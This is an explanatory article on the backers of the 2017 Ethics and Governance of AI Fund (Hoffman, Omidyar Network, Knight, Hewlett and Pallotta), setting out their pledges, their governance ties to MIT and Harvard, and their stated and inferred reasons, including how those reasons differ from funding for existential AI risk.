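# Who funded the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, and why

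## The fund and how its backers described AI

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund was a pool of philanthropic money for research, education and advocacy on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Five backers announced it on 10 January 2017 with pledges of $27 million. Two university centres, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, were its "anchor institutions", which helped govern the fund and also received most of its money. The fund and the research it paid for came to be called the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which ran until 2022.

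The backers described AI as already part of everyday decisions, and they complained that too few kinds of people had a say in it. Other donors in those years gave because they feared that a future AI might escape human control. Much of the press conflated these concerns in January 2017, so any account of why the five backers gave has to start with what they wrote.

### Pledges and control

The joint press release on Omidyar Network's website (2017) gives the size of each pledge. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* adds the names of the fund's "principals", who lead it.

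| Backer | Pledge | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman, founder of LinkedIn and partner at the venture capital firm Greylock | $10 million | Hoffman |
| Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam | $10 million | Pierre Omidyar |
| John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, a funder of journalism, the arts and cities | $5 million | Alberto Ibargüen, its president |
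| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | $1 million | none |
| Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment firm Raptor Group | $1 million | none |

The backers expected the total to grow as other funders joined. In their 2022 evaluation of the Initiative for the research firm Caribou Digital, Etulain, Barry and Horváth put the sum raised at $26 million.

The Miami Foundation was the fund's fiscal sponsor, according to MIT Media Lab's July 2017 release, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. This means that it held and paid out money for a project that others ran. The foundation is a charity that works to improve life in Greater Miami and also manages funds for other organisations, including Knight.

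At first, those others were the eight principals. Besides the three in the table, they were Joi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi of the Media Lab, Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain of the Berkman Klein Center, and Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland. The anchor institutions had four of the eight places and the backers three. According to the release, Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight and the two anchor institutions would form the governing board that handed out awards. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* less specifically describes a small board with leaders from "each participating foundation and institution", which would include Hewlett. Because the release and the FAQ agree, it seems more likely that the two $1 million donors had no vote at the start.

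The anchor institutions therefore sat on the body that made the awards and stood to receive a good share of them. Nobody hid this, and Knight stated in the FAQ that it planned no open call for applications. It argued that basing the initiative at two universities would bring in perspectives that an industry-driven effort might not.

The fund adopted a more formal structure in October 2017, when it set up a steering committee of 18 members, 6 of them with votes, to advise on procedure and on the choice of grantees. The committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, who coordinated the selection of projects with the two centres and oversaw all grants. Etulain and colleagues describe the intended style as a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formal process. The fund had already announced its first $7.6 million in July. The principals presumably settled that round themselves, since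 the anchor institutions had addressed the cover memo for their joint proposal, dated 1 June, to them. The July 2017 grants are therefore fairly direct evidence of what Hoffman, Omidyar and Ibargüen were willing to pay for. Grants from 2019 are less direct evidence, because they had passed through a committee, a director and the director's contacts.

### The events of 2016

Etulain and colleagues write that the Initiative was conceived in 2016 and list five events from that year as background. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported racial bias in software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot, the first fatal crash of its kind. Facebook, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google founded the Partnership on AI, an industry body for good practice. Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected a president, both amid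 misinformation on social media. Martin Tisné of Luminate, an organisation founded by the Omidyar Group, remembered AI ethics in 2016 as "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all".

The list is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because the evaluators wrote it about five years later and offered it as context. The January 2017 release mentions none of the five events, and Knight's FAQ mentions only the Partnership on AI, as a fellow effort. Ibargüen did say in July 2017 that the first grants would concentrate on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, which match the election misinformation, the ProPublica report and the Tesla crash fairly closely. But they would also match if the backers had simply chosen topics that were widely discussed in the field.

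### The launch text

In the release, the backers said algorithms that learn from large amounts of data are changing which news people see, which loans they can get and what work they do, and that this influence is "pervasive but often concealed". They argued that a broad range of people should therefore shape AI: social scientists, ethicists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists, lawyers and policymakers, alongside the engineers and companies already involved.

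The word "concealed" matters because a person whom a bank turns down for a loan may never learn that software made the decision, and so cannot contest it. The Berkman Klein Center used almost the same paragraph in its own launch statement but left out "concealed" and wrote only of a "pervasive impact". The difference may only be editing, though Hoffman returned to the point in the release and called the data and code behind such decisions largely invisible.

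The remedy rests on the assumption, which the backers did not spell out at length, that AI turns out well or badly depending on whose values go into it. Ibargüen came closest to stating it with a remark that algorithms have parents. If that is right, it makes sense to fund a wider range of people to shape AI. But everyone on the list of new voices is there by profession or office. The people who are refused the loans are covered elsewhere in the release, by Ibargüen's reference to the communities that AI will affect and by a question about bringing more constituencies into the field.

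That question is one of five that the backers said the fund "might address". The other four are how to explain a complex field to outsiders, how to make moral values central to the design of technology, what controls would limit AI's harm to society while keeping its benefits, and how engineers and entrepreneurs can go on innovating and making a profit while the public stays informed and its interests count. Only the question about controls is broad enough to cover a catastrophe, but its heading, "Advancing accountable and fair AI", suggests a focus on courts and lenders. In the question about innovation, the backers treated the freedom to profit as something to preserve, and they did not propose slowing AI down anywhere in the release.

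Later descriptions of the fund often credit it with serving the public interest, democracy and justice. These words have different origins.

The phrase "public interest" appears in the opening sentence of the release, in one of the five questions, in Knight's statement of the fund's goal, and in the announcements from both universities.

The word "democracy" occurs once in the release, in the closing paragraph, where Knight says it wants informed and engaged communities because a healthy democracy needs them. That sentence describes Knight's general mission and has nothing to do with AI. On a later project page, *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative*, the Berkman Klein Center includes in its own research agenda the question of how automated technologies on media platforms are "reshaping democratic norms".

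"Justice" appears in the release only as part of "criminal justice", one of the sectors Hoffman lists. It appears as a value on the Initiative's website, which describes the aim as technology that vindicates "fairness, human autonomy, and justice". Etulain and colleagues repeat this phrase from the request for proposals for their evaluation. The wording probably came more from the anchor institutions than from any donor, because the site presents the Initiative as a joint project of the two university centres and Zittrain had already used "human autonomy" at the launch.

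### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects, for instance through AI that people cannot control. This worry was well known by 2017. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes a 2014 warning that the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote with Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

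Under that division, the launch text is almost entirely about who controls AI. A news feed or a credit score can do serious damage, but a company or a legislature can choose to change it or switch it off. Bringing in lawyers and philosophers is a plausible answer to the complaint that the wrong people are making those choices, but it is much less clear that it would help with a machine that nobody can switch off.

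Knight Foundation's FAQ is further evidence of this. In answer to a question about how the fund differed from other AI initiatives of the past year, the foundation credited the White House, the research institute Data & Society, the Partnership on AI, AI100 (a long-running study of AI at Stanford University) and AI Now, which held symposia on AI's social effects. None of them works mainly on existential risk. The one-year limit explains some omissions, such as the Future of Life Institute, the best-known group focused on that risk, which dates from 2014. It does not explain the omission of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which opened in 2016 with $5.5 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* (2017), an article in Inside Philanthropy.

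Still, there are reasons not to read this silence as a rejection. MIT News reported at the launch that the board was choosing a group of expert advisers that would include Tegmark, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The board would be unlikely to want him if it thought the subject foolish. Johnson (2017) pointed out in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* that Hoffman had also joined Elon Musk and others in December 2015 to create OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

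Six months later, John Bracken, Knight's vice-president for technology and innovation, came closest to a direct statement from a backer when he told the news site TechCrunch that discussion of AI was "no longer a far-off, speculative thing". The Media Lab carries the article on its site as *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*. The reporter had asked whether grantees faced concrete expectations, and Bracken went on to talk about deliverables over the next twelve months. His remark could be read as a dig at people who worry about superintelligence, but it shows only a preference for present problems and leaves open what he thought of distant ones. The Initiative similarly calls its chosen fields "near-term" on its website, without comment on the long term.

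Headline writers did not make this distinction. TechRadar's *Tech giants are funding a defensive war chest* joked that the money would stop an AI from using the world's central heating to wipe out humanity. Benzinga's *This Fund Will Try To Prevent Skynet From Actually Happening* referred to the computer system that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but its last sentence described research on keeping AI fair and open in schools, transport and criminal justice. IBTimes UK's *Tech billionaires create $27m research fund to protect humanity from harmful AI* also had an alarming headline, but its quotations were about bias and hidden code. The oddest case is *New $27 million fund aims to save humanity from destructive AI*, in which Furness wrote a few paragraphs down that not all concerns about AI are apocalyptic, and gave as examples software that wrongly rated black defendants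 as more likely to reoffend than white ones and an algorithm that showed women advertisements for lower-paid jobs. Johnson, writing for VentureBeat from the same announcement, did not mention rogue machines.

Several of these reports mention the fund alongside Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute or the founding of OpenAI, and the gift makes a useful comparison. Galef (2015) announced it for the institute in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, describing it as money for keeping AI beneficial to humanity. Musk was also an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which reported that most of the money would go to technical research (CSER, 2015). The institute ran an open competition and by July 2015 had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to receive about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts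 Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 for the programme.

One of the 37 projects was about keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values, a subject the launch text of January 2017 did not mention. Others dealt with AI that explains its decisions and with AI's economic effects, and would have suited either programme. The institute did not want the killer-robot story either. Tegmark complained that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", which suggests that the headlines of 2017 would have been wrong about Musk's gift too.

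The fund was 2.7 times the size of Musk's gift, and Inside Philanthropy called it the largest pool so far for watchdog work of this kind. It soon lost its lead over other AI donors. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, the laboratory Hoffman had helped start fifteen months earlier. Open Philanthropy classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, part of its work on global catastrophes. The grant also put Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected that partnership to do more good than the money.

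## The Knight and Hewlett foundations

Knight pledged half as much as Hoffman or Omidyar Network but did much of the explaining at the launch. The Berkman Klein Center lists a press release, a FAQ, a blog post and a video interview with Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen. Hewlett explained very little, so its reasons have to be inferred from one grant record and work it was already funding in a neighbouring field.

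### Ibargüen's argument

The blog post is the fullest version of Knight's case. Cindy Taylor, a magazine publisher, reprinted a long extract from it, and lines from it appear under Ibargüen's name in El Cronista's *Los fundadores de LinkedIn y eBay crean fondo millonario* and in an article by Thilmany, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Helps Humanity*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers bring their own values and assumptions to the algorithms they write, so a computer that makes decisions for people is not neutral.
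2. Those algorithms shape what information people see, how much money they can borrow and what health care they receive.
3. Whoever chooses the values, and whoever controls how computers apply them, will therefore help define the digital age.
4. Democracy depends on informed and engaged communities, which Knight exists to support.
5. AI therefore falls within Knight's mission. Exploring it, Ibargüen wrote, "is a natural".

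Ibargüen defended the claim about programmers in a 2017 interview on Denver Frederick's radio programme about philanthropy. He imagined someone of about 21 in Mountain View, where Google is based, probably male and almost certainly white, who adds bias to an algorithm "even by what he's leaving out". He recalled that about three years earlier a Google search for "thug" had returned only pictures of young black men. By 2017 the pictures showed men of several races, which he took as a sign that somebody at the company makes choices.

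The example supports part of Ibargüen's argument. A company that can correct its results can also be held responsible for them, which is reason enough to discuss governance. But the example does not show that a programmer's values produced the first set of pictures. Image search relies heavily on the words people put next to photographs online, so the prejudice may have come from the web at large. Joi Ito of the Media Lab raised this kind of problem in the joint release on Omidyar Network's website, where he worried that machines which people "train" would perpetuate and amplify society's biases. A more varied group of programmers might help with the bias Ibargüen described, but it would do less about bias in the data, which someone has to find by testing what the system produces.

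The connection between algorithms and Knight's mission is looser. News feeds plainly affect how well informed a community is, but the link is weak for loans and health care. In its FAQ, the Knight Foundation justified the connection by treating culture, political discourse, work and where people live as things that "define us as engaged and fulfilled human beings". On so broad a reading, almost any technology would fall within the mission. Ibargüen made a closer connection when Frederick remarked that companies such as Facebook and Google now control access to information. He said this was one of the reasons for his interest in AI, because AI agents were determining what people know or think they know.

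His other statements and spending also suggest that information was his main concern. The Miami Herald reported that at a journalism seminar in early 2017 he announced an open call for ideas against misinformation, then named the AI fund and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University as existing projects that had become even more relevant. He had set up the institute to defend free speech as courts work out how it applies online. Knight gave it $30 million, six times the $5 million it pledged to the AI fund. *John Palfrey to lead MacArthur Foundation* (Harvard University News Office, 2019) gives Knight's annual payout as about $125 million, so the AI pledge equalled about 4% of a year's spending. The fund was therefore a fairly small addition to Knight's large programme on news and free speech.

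Ibargüen's reasoning for the launch predated it. In a late 2016 strategy essay, excerpted in NFOIC's *Thriving in the gray*, he argued that the values in lines of code were affecting what people think, do and share. Knight's John Bracken raised advances in AI with local news publishers in Chicago the same year, according to LION Publishers' *Knight Foundation's John Bracken says 'adaptability' is key for news orgs* (2016).

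### From newspapers to experiments

Ibargüen came to Knight in 2005 from the *Miami Herald*, where he had been publisher. Inside Philanthropy's *The Futurist*, a profile from December 2016, describes him as a lover of newspapers who spent his last decade in the business watching the internet and readers' new habits ruin them. He told Frederick that publishers had put the printed paper on the web the way a dull director films a book, so faithfully that the viewer sees the pages turn.

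He concluded from this that a foundation that supports informed communities had to look ahead, and that nobody yet knew how people would get their news. The connection with AI is an inference, though an easy one. Engineers outside journalism had changed how people got their news, publishers had reacted late, and by 2016 algorithms were changing it again.

His first answer at Knight was to fund experiments. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that he ended the foundation's long practice of endowing journalism professorships and put tens of millions of dollars into unproven media technology, young leaders and small news outlets. The best-known program was the Knight News Challenge, a $25 million contest that began in 2006. When his staff drafted three pages of rules for it, he rejected them, saying rules would only bring in "variations on themes we've already imagined". Tim Berners-Lee, the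 inventor of the World Wide Web, won an early grant for work on instant fact-checking. Knight added contests for the arts in 2008 and for cities in 2014. *From Journalism to Information* (Lewis, 2012) studied how the foundation was changing.

Ibargüen insisted that all this was in the founders' spirit. John and James Knight, who set up the foundation in 1950, had published a fax edition of the *Herald* for a year from 1948, decades before most people had heard of a fax machine.

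The AI fund fits this habit only in part. Knight expected the first year to be "experimental and iterative", and Ibargüen called the subject "a bit more 'out there'" than a pop-up swimming pool that Knight had paid for in Philadelphia. But the fund planned no open call, while the News Challenge had consisted almost entirely of one. Ibargüen had been losing faith in contests for some time. Nieman Lab (2013) reported him saying that the News Challenge "may be finished", and by the end of 2016 he wanted to put more money into the most promising projects. When Frederick asked which promising projects Knight was now backing, Ibargüen named the AI fund. It had barely started and could not yet have shown results, but Knight knew the people who would receive the money.

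### Board ties to the two universities

Ito had been a Knight trustee since 2011. Knight Foundation's *Joichi Ito* lists him on the board's Nominating and Program Committees while he was director of the Media Lab, and PBS News' *Director of MIT's Media Lab steps down over Epstein ties* reports that he stayed on the board until September 2019. Council on Foundations' *Alberto Ibargüen*, a biography from Ibargüen's time as Knight's president, places him on MIT's visiting committee for the Media Lab. Knight and MIT also ran a conference on civic media together, where Ibargüen questioned the future of the News Challenge.

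John Palfrey, who ran what was then called the Berkman Center from 2002 to 2008, was chairman of Knight's board in January 2017. He became a trustee in 2011. The board unanimously elected him as its next chair in September 2013, according to The Phillipian's *Palfrey Unanimously Elected Chair of Knight Foundation* (2013). Harvard University News Office dates his chairmanship from 2014 and describes him as still chair in March 2019. He told The Phillipian, a student newspaper, that Knight's work was about using information "to strengthen democracy at a local level", so he shared Ibargüen's view of the mission.

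One of Knight's trustees therefore led one of the two anchor institutions when Knight made its pledge, and Knight's chairman had once led the other. These ties help explain why Knight chose the two centres without a competition. They may also help explain its interest in AI, since Ito had been writing about AI and had discussed it with President Obama in an interview for *Wired*.

But the board seats don't establish who proposed the two centres, or whether Ito and Palfrey voted on the money or recused themselves. Knight was also the smallest of the three backers on the governing board and could not have forced its choices on Hoffman and Omidyar. Ibargüen also had a reason on the merits, since he considered both centres among the leading ones on internet issues, though a sceptic could reply that he would naturally think well of places his colleagues had run. Ito's position was the most awkward.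 He was at once a trustee of a donor, a principal of the fund and the head of a recipient, which is a conflict of interest even if everyone behaved well. That conflict weakens any claim that Knight picked the best available recipients, but it has much less bearing on whether Ibargüen believed what he wrote about algorithms.

### Equity and "bright shiny objects"

Knight's record is a good test of whether "social justice" describes its reasons, because a watchdog had pressed it on that point thirteen months before the launch. The watchdog, the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), reviews how well foundations serve people with little money or power. In a release announcing its assessment, *Knight Foundation Needs to Pursue Innovation with Equity in Mind* (2015), NCRP praised Knight's willingness to take risks but found that its support for marginalised communities had been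 declining. It asked Knight to commit explicitly to equity, meaning more grants that benefit and involve poor residents, communities of color and other marginalised groups. More than a quarter of Knight's grant dollars were still meant for such communities, according to Dorfman (2015) in *New Philamplify Report Examines the Knight Foundation*.

The other complaint was about purpose. The committee's researchers interviewed 30 grantees, 19 other stakeholders, partner funders and Knight's staff. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Bright and Shiny Syndrome* reports that nine stakeholders used some form of the phrase "bright and shiny objects" for what Knight liked to fund. One grantee spoke of Knight "falling in love with some techy guy".

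NCRP's evidence of decline covers only grants from 2004 to 2012. Inside Philanthropy pointed out that a longer period would have included $20.8 million that Knight gave in late 2012 to advance the engagement of black men and boys in American society. In the December 2016 profile, Ibargüen rejected NCRP's standard rather than citing this grant. He said NCRP wanted Knight to become a different foundation from the one Jack and Jim Knight had set up "to create engaged and informed communities". He was more receptive to the charge about shiny objects, which he said matched Knight's own sense that it was time to experiment less and invest in what worked.

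Knight announced the AI fund the following month. The foundation's president had just declined to make equity its purpose, so he is unlikely to have joined for the sake of social justice, and he did not say that he had. He spoke of diversity in the joint release and to Frederick, but mainly as something democracy needs. He told Frederick that people who hear only from others like themselves have trouble finding the middle ground where they can compromise. On that view, a racist search result is a problem because it distorts what the public knows, and a foundation can object to it without a wider programme of redistributing money or power.

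Ibargüen showed concern about injustice. He had worked as a legal aid lawyer, and after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 he wrote of "a moment of justice and a moment of change", a line in Knight Foundation's *Alberto Ibargüen*. But he wrote this more than three years after the pledge, so it is poor evidence of why Knight made it.

It is harder to say whether the AI fund was itself a shiny object. Knight wrote in the FAQ that "AI is a hot issue today", the sort of remark its critics had in mind. But a $5 million pledge to a fund built around two established centres has little in common with the small one-off grants that NCRP's interviewees complained about. The criticism about unclear goals applies best. NCRP had asked Knight to explain how innovative projects would lead to lasting change. Ibargüen explained why AI mattered to Knight, but he was vague about how research at Harvard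 and MIT would leave the residents of Akron or Macon better informed.

### Knight's later work on AI

Ibargüen's presidency ended in 2024, according to the Knight Institute's *Alberto Ibargüen*. By then Knight had already begun to treat AI as a tool for newsrooms as well as a gatekeeper of what people read. In December 2019 it published a newsletter with the hopeful title *How AI could become a 'superfood' for journalism* (Knight Foundation, 2019). In May 2021 it announced $3 million to help local news organisations use AI and become financially sustainable. The Partnership on AI (2021) reported receiving a fifth of that for a three-year project on the ethics of AI in journalism.

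Under Ibargüen's successor, Maribel Pérez Wadsworth, Knight created the post of vice president for AI and Insights in May 2025 and gave it to Kelly Jin, the president's chief of staff. A copy of the announcement on the Tuesday Forum Charlotte website (2025) describes a job that, despite its title, is largely about Knight itself, including how it uses data to judge its grants and how it can draw on what it already knows. Jin has since left the post, according to Shorenstein Center's *Kelly Jin*.

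AI was also a theme of the Knight Media Forum in 2026, alongside the First Amendment and the state of news and information. According to the Ford Foundation (2026), Wadsworth told the forum that reliable information should be as standard in a community as clean water. The Tow-Knight Center, a journalism centre at the City University of New York that Knight helped to establish, has focused since 2025 on how generative AI affects reporting, distribution and business strategy.

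All of these projects except Jin's address AI in connection with news. None covers loans or health care, which Ibargüen's essay discussed. This fits the view that Knight was always mainly interested in information, but a new president and the arrival of chatbots in newsrooms could also explain the change.

### Hewlett's grant and its cyber programme

The joint release does not quote anyone from Hewlett. Hewlett's stated purpose appears in its grant record, *For The Ethics And Governance Of Artificial Intelligence Fund* (2017), which shows a 12-month award to the Miami Foundation on 7 August 2017. The fund had already announced its first grants by then, so those grants are poor evidence of what Hewlett wanted.

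According to the record, the fund was an effort to develop "a shared understanding" of the ethics and social effects of AI and machine learning. It was meant to bridge gaps between the humanities, law, the social sciences, computing and engineering, support applied research and public awareness, and encourage a "learning network" across these fields. Ibargüen had complained about whose values get into the code, while Hewlett's complaint, as far as the record shows, was that experts in different fields did not understand one another. But Knight's FAQ had used much the same language about bridging the humanities and computing, so Hewlett may simply have adapted the fund's own description.

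Hewlett's other funding provides better evidence. Its Cyber Initiative spent $163.6 million from 2014 to 2023 on building expertise in cyber policy, which Hewlett defined broadly to include privacy, surveillance and internet governance. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) lists the gaps that prompted the initiative. Government and industry were spending heavily on security without a clear plan for governing it. Few people, if any, understood both technology and policy, and those who did had no community in which to develop a common vocabulary. Some technologists and policy experts actively distrusted one another.

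The Hewlett Foundation gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as "anchor academic institutions". Larry Kramer, then its president, described the grants in a foundation announcement as "seed capital to begin generating thoughtful options" before society made lasting choices about the internet.

The AI fund had the same design. It used universities as anchors and provided early money to develop people who could work across disciplines, because the field had too few of them. The subjects were also close, since the two anchor institutions' joint "Assembly" programme had brought developers together to work on cybersecurity before the fund paid for a version about AI. Hewlett may well have seen the fund as an inexpensive extension of an approach it already believed in, but no statement by its staff confirms this, and Informing Change do not mention the fund in their summary of the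 programme. The size of Hewlett's pledge to the AI fund is at least consistent with a minor commitment, because each of the three university grants was fifteen times as large.

Hewlett returned to AI with far more money in July 2026, when it announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative at the Aspen Security Forum. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) aims to provide $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had already made $10 million in exploratory grants to institutions including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University. The initiative's priorities include defending power grids, water systems, hospitals and the information ecosystem against threats that AI makes possible. It also aims to reduce the security risks of new technologies while there is still time to put safeguards in place, and to help American states and allied governments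 write rules.

Hewlett's focus has moved from ethics to security. In 2017 it paid for scholars to study AI's effects on society, and in 2026 its president, Amber Miller, spoke of vulnerabilities and of "bad actors who would misuse them". Its approach has changed less. Hewlett still wants to fund independent institutions and bring together people who "don't always see eye to eye". It still prefers immediate problems, and describes the work as "near-term, creative solutions to security challenges". An attack on a hospital's computers could be catastrophic for the people in it, but that is a different risk from an AI that nobody can control.

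Hewlett's later programme is weak evidence of why the foundation joined in 2017, because it began nine years afterwards under another president. The programme's origins are more useful evidence. Hewlett put Eli Sugarman, the former director of the Cyber Initiative, in charge of the start-up phase. The foundation named the Cyber Initiative and its own earlier programmes on nuclear security and conflict resolution as forerunners, but not the AI fund.

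## Pierre Omidyar, Reid Hoffman and Jim Pallotta

Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman together pledged nearly three-quarters of the fund, but each contributed only a few sentences to the joint release. The other evidence of their reasons comes from how Omidyar Network worked, Hoffman's writing and business interests, and what both did about AI afterwards.

### Omidyar and the "earliest stages of design"

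In 2017 Omidyar Network both gave grants to charities and bought stakes in companies, which was unusual for a donor. It was legally both a limited liability company and a charitable foundation, according to *Omidyar Network*, a profile by the Center for International Media Assistance. In the joint release, Omidyar Network described its purpose as "harnessing the power of markets to create opportunity". It had committed more than $1 billion to companies and non-profits in fields including emerging technology, education, property rights and what it called governance and citizen engagement.

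In the same release, Pierre Omidyar said that as "a technologist" he was impressed by the speed of AI's development, and that as "a philanthropist and humanitarian" he did not want people to overlook its human effects. He said Omidyar Network was joining so that ethics, accountability and governance would be considered "from the earliest stages of design".

Ibargüen had complained about whose values go into the code. Omidyar's point was more about timing. A bank can change what counts as a good borrower with a decision in a meeting if it hasn't yet built a scoring system, but once its lending is built around one, the same change requires new data, new software and new routines for the staff.

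Omidyar's argument is sensible, but companies do most of the designing, and the fund would pay universities and advocacy groups. For the money to have the effect Omidyar hoped for, the researchers it funded had to reach engineers before the products were finished. The planned AI version of the "Assembly" programme was one way to do this. Knight Foundation described it as a three-week course at Harvard for people from the technology industry, followed by twelve weeks of joint work.

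Johnson reported at the launch that Omidyar Network had also invested in an AI company, Koko, which used deep learning to make voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa more empathetic.

### How the pledge passed to Luminate

Etulain and colleagues credit Omidyar's $10 million to Luminate, which did not exist when the backers announced the fund. Luminate began in 2018 with the portfolio of Omidyar Network's Governance & Citizen Engagement initiative, according to Luminate's *Alumni*, a list of organisations it used to support. It appears to have inherited the AI pledge too. Its website now carries *Martin Tisné discusses recently launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a notice about a television interview Tisné gave on the new fund. The two names therefore refer to the same donor and the same $10 million.

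Omidyar Network had a separate initiative for emerging technology, yet the pledge ended up with Luminate, whose staff had worked on open government and independent media. This hints at how Omidyar's staff thought about AI. Luminate's chief executive, Stephen King, told Alliance magazine in 2019 that they had started out when it was plausible to think of technology as "a great liberalising force", an idea he said now sounded outmoded. He said Brexit, the election of Donald Trump and the rise of authoritarianism had "checked that assumption". Omidyar, who sat on the board and whom King called passionate about these issues, agreed with his colleagues that the work needed its own organisation.

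By then the team had put $306 million into about 230 organisations in 18 countries. Only about 15% of the portfolio was company shares, so this part of Omidyar's philanthropy was much closer to an ordinary grant-maker than the phrase "investment firm" suggests.

King was explaining why Luminate had split off, and he did not mention the AI fund. Still, his account is better evidence that the votes of 2016 mattered to Omidyar than the evaluators' list of that year's events, because it comes from inside Omidyar's organisation. King called deepfakes, election manipulation and harmful images on Instagram "existential threats", by which he meant dangers to individuals and democracies, not human extinction.

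Tisné told the evaluators in an interview on 12 January 2022 that AI ethics in 2016 "hadn't taken shape at all". They write that "the funders recalled" this, but their note cites only Tisné. If he was right, funding two universities with a loose brief was reasonable, because there were few specialist organisations to choose from. He may have overstated it, since Knight's FAQ listed several groups that had already done significant work by the launch, and an early backer has some interest in remembering the field as empty.

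### Hoffman and invisible code

Hoffman said in the release that there was "an urgency to ensure that AI benefits society and minimizes harm". He said AI decisions can influence education, transportation, health care, criminal justice and the economy, but that the data and code behind those decisions "can be largely invisible".

Hoffman, who had spent his career building and financing technology companies, did not propose that they let outsiders inspect their code. Inspection is the natural remedy for invisible code and would help a defendant with a wrong risk score, but much of the code was invisible because companies treated it as a trade secret.

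Hoffman's longer statements from the period only partly match this one. In June 2016, seven months before the launch, he wrote an enthusiastic essay for *MIT Sloan Management Review*. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Set Information Free* predicted that specialised AI would turn management into a combination of art and science by applying data science to the way people interact at work. But software that analyses what employees say to one another could also become the sort of unseen judge he warned about the following January.

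He came closer to the fund's concerns in November 2017, when he appeared at a conference with Joi Ito, whose Media Lab was by then receiving the fund's money. MIT Technology Review (2017) reported that he discussed two organisations developing AI to benefit society, presumably OpenAI and the fund, and, in the magazine's paraphrase, the importance of adjusting data sets "so as not to create social injustice". Even in paraphrase, this is closer to giving social justice as a reason than anything Ibargüen said about Knight's pledge.

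Hoffman repeated the fund's main argument as chair of the advisory board of Stanford HAI, a university institute for human-centred AI. He wrote that the institute would bring in "policy-makers, legal experts, ethicists, philosophers, economists, and scientists" and ensure that participants were diverse in race, gender and culture. The fund's launch release gave nearly the same list, plus faith leaders. No co-funders had to approve the Stanford statement, so it is fairly good evidence that Hoffman believed in the fund's remedy and had not merely signed a text that others wrote.

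### Hoffman's interests in AI companies

Hoffman's connections to the industry changed a good deal over these years, so the dates matter:

- From about 2010 he was at Greylock. Microsoft (2017) gave his time there as seven years, and he was still a partner in February 2025.
- In December 2015 he helped create OpenAI, which Johnson describes as a $1 billion non-profit.
- Until December 2016 he was executive chairman of LinkedIn. His role ended when Microsoft completed its $26 billion purchase of the company, according to GeekWire.
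- On 14 March 2017 he joined Microsoft's board.
- From about early 2018 until March 2023 he sat on OpenAI's board. The dates follow from a post called "My five years on the OpenAI board", which appears under 3 March 2023 in Hoffman's *artificial intelligence* archive.
- By September 2023 he was also a co-founder of Inflection AI, an AI start-up. The *Financial Times* identified him that way when it published an essay by Hoffman (2023), *We must shape the AI tools that will in turn shape us*.

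When the initiative launched, Hoffman was a partner at Greylock, was involved in OpenAI and had just sold LinkedIn to Microsoft. The board seats and Inflection came later, so they cannot have been reasons for his pledge unless he already expected them.

Hoffman joined Microsoft's board nine weeks later and announced the move in *The Mission Continues*. GeekWire's *LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman joins Microsoft board following $26B acquisition* quotes him on what he hoped to contribute, including help with adding AI to the company's products. When the fund announced its first grants in July, one of its principals was therefore a director of a major AI developer. The July release from Omidyar Network (2017) disclosed the Microsoft seat in its description of Hoffman.

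Omidyar and Hoffman gave the same amount and used similar language about fast-moving technology and its effects on people, but Hoffman had much more at stake. His companies could lose money under strict AI rules and make money if the public trusted AI. Critics who later argued that "ethical AI" served the industry could point to him more easily than to any other backer. His financial interest makes his motives harder to read, because the gift would have made sense both for a worried citizen and for an investor who wanted the public to accept AI. It does not show that his stated reason was a pretext, since software that secretly scored people was a real problem regardless of who raised it.

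### Hoffman on existential risk

OpenAI's founders, including Hoffman, spoke of working "for the future of humanity". That suggests he took AI's long-term consequences seriously, though OpenAI set out to develop AI as well as to make it safe. In a June 2016 essay, he mentioned "science fiction's robot overlords" only to say that he did not have them in mind.

Hoffman became more openly optimistic after using GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in the summer of 2022. He told Fortune (2023) that it was the "watershed moment" he had been predicting, and that he thought of AI as "amplification intelligence". He wrote a book with GPT-4 as co-author to demonstrate the idea.

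Hoffman's 2025 book *Superagency* is subtitled *What Could Possibly Go Right With Our AI Future?*, a phrase he had used as the title of a post in March 2019. According to eWeek, the book responds to dystopian fears by arguing that AI tools amplify people's abilities and do not control them. Hoffman compares AI to the car, which gave individuals "superpowers of physical mobility".

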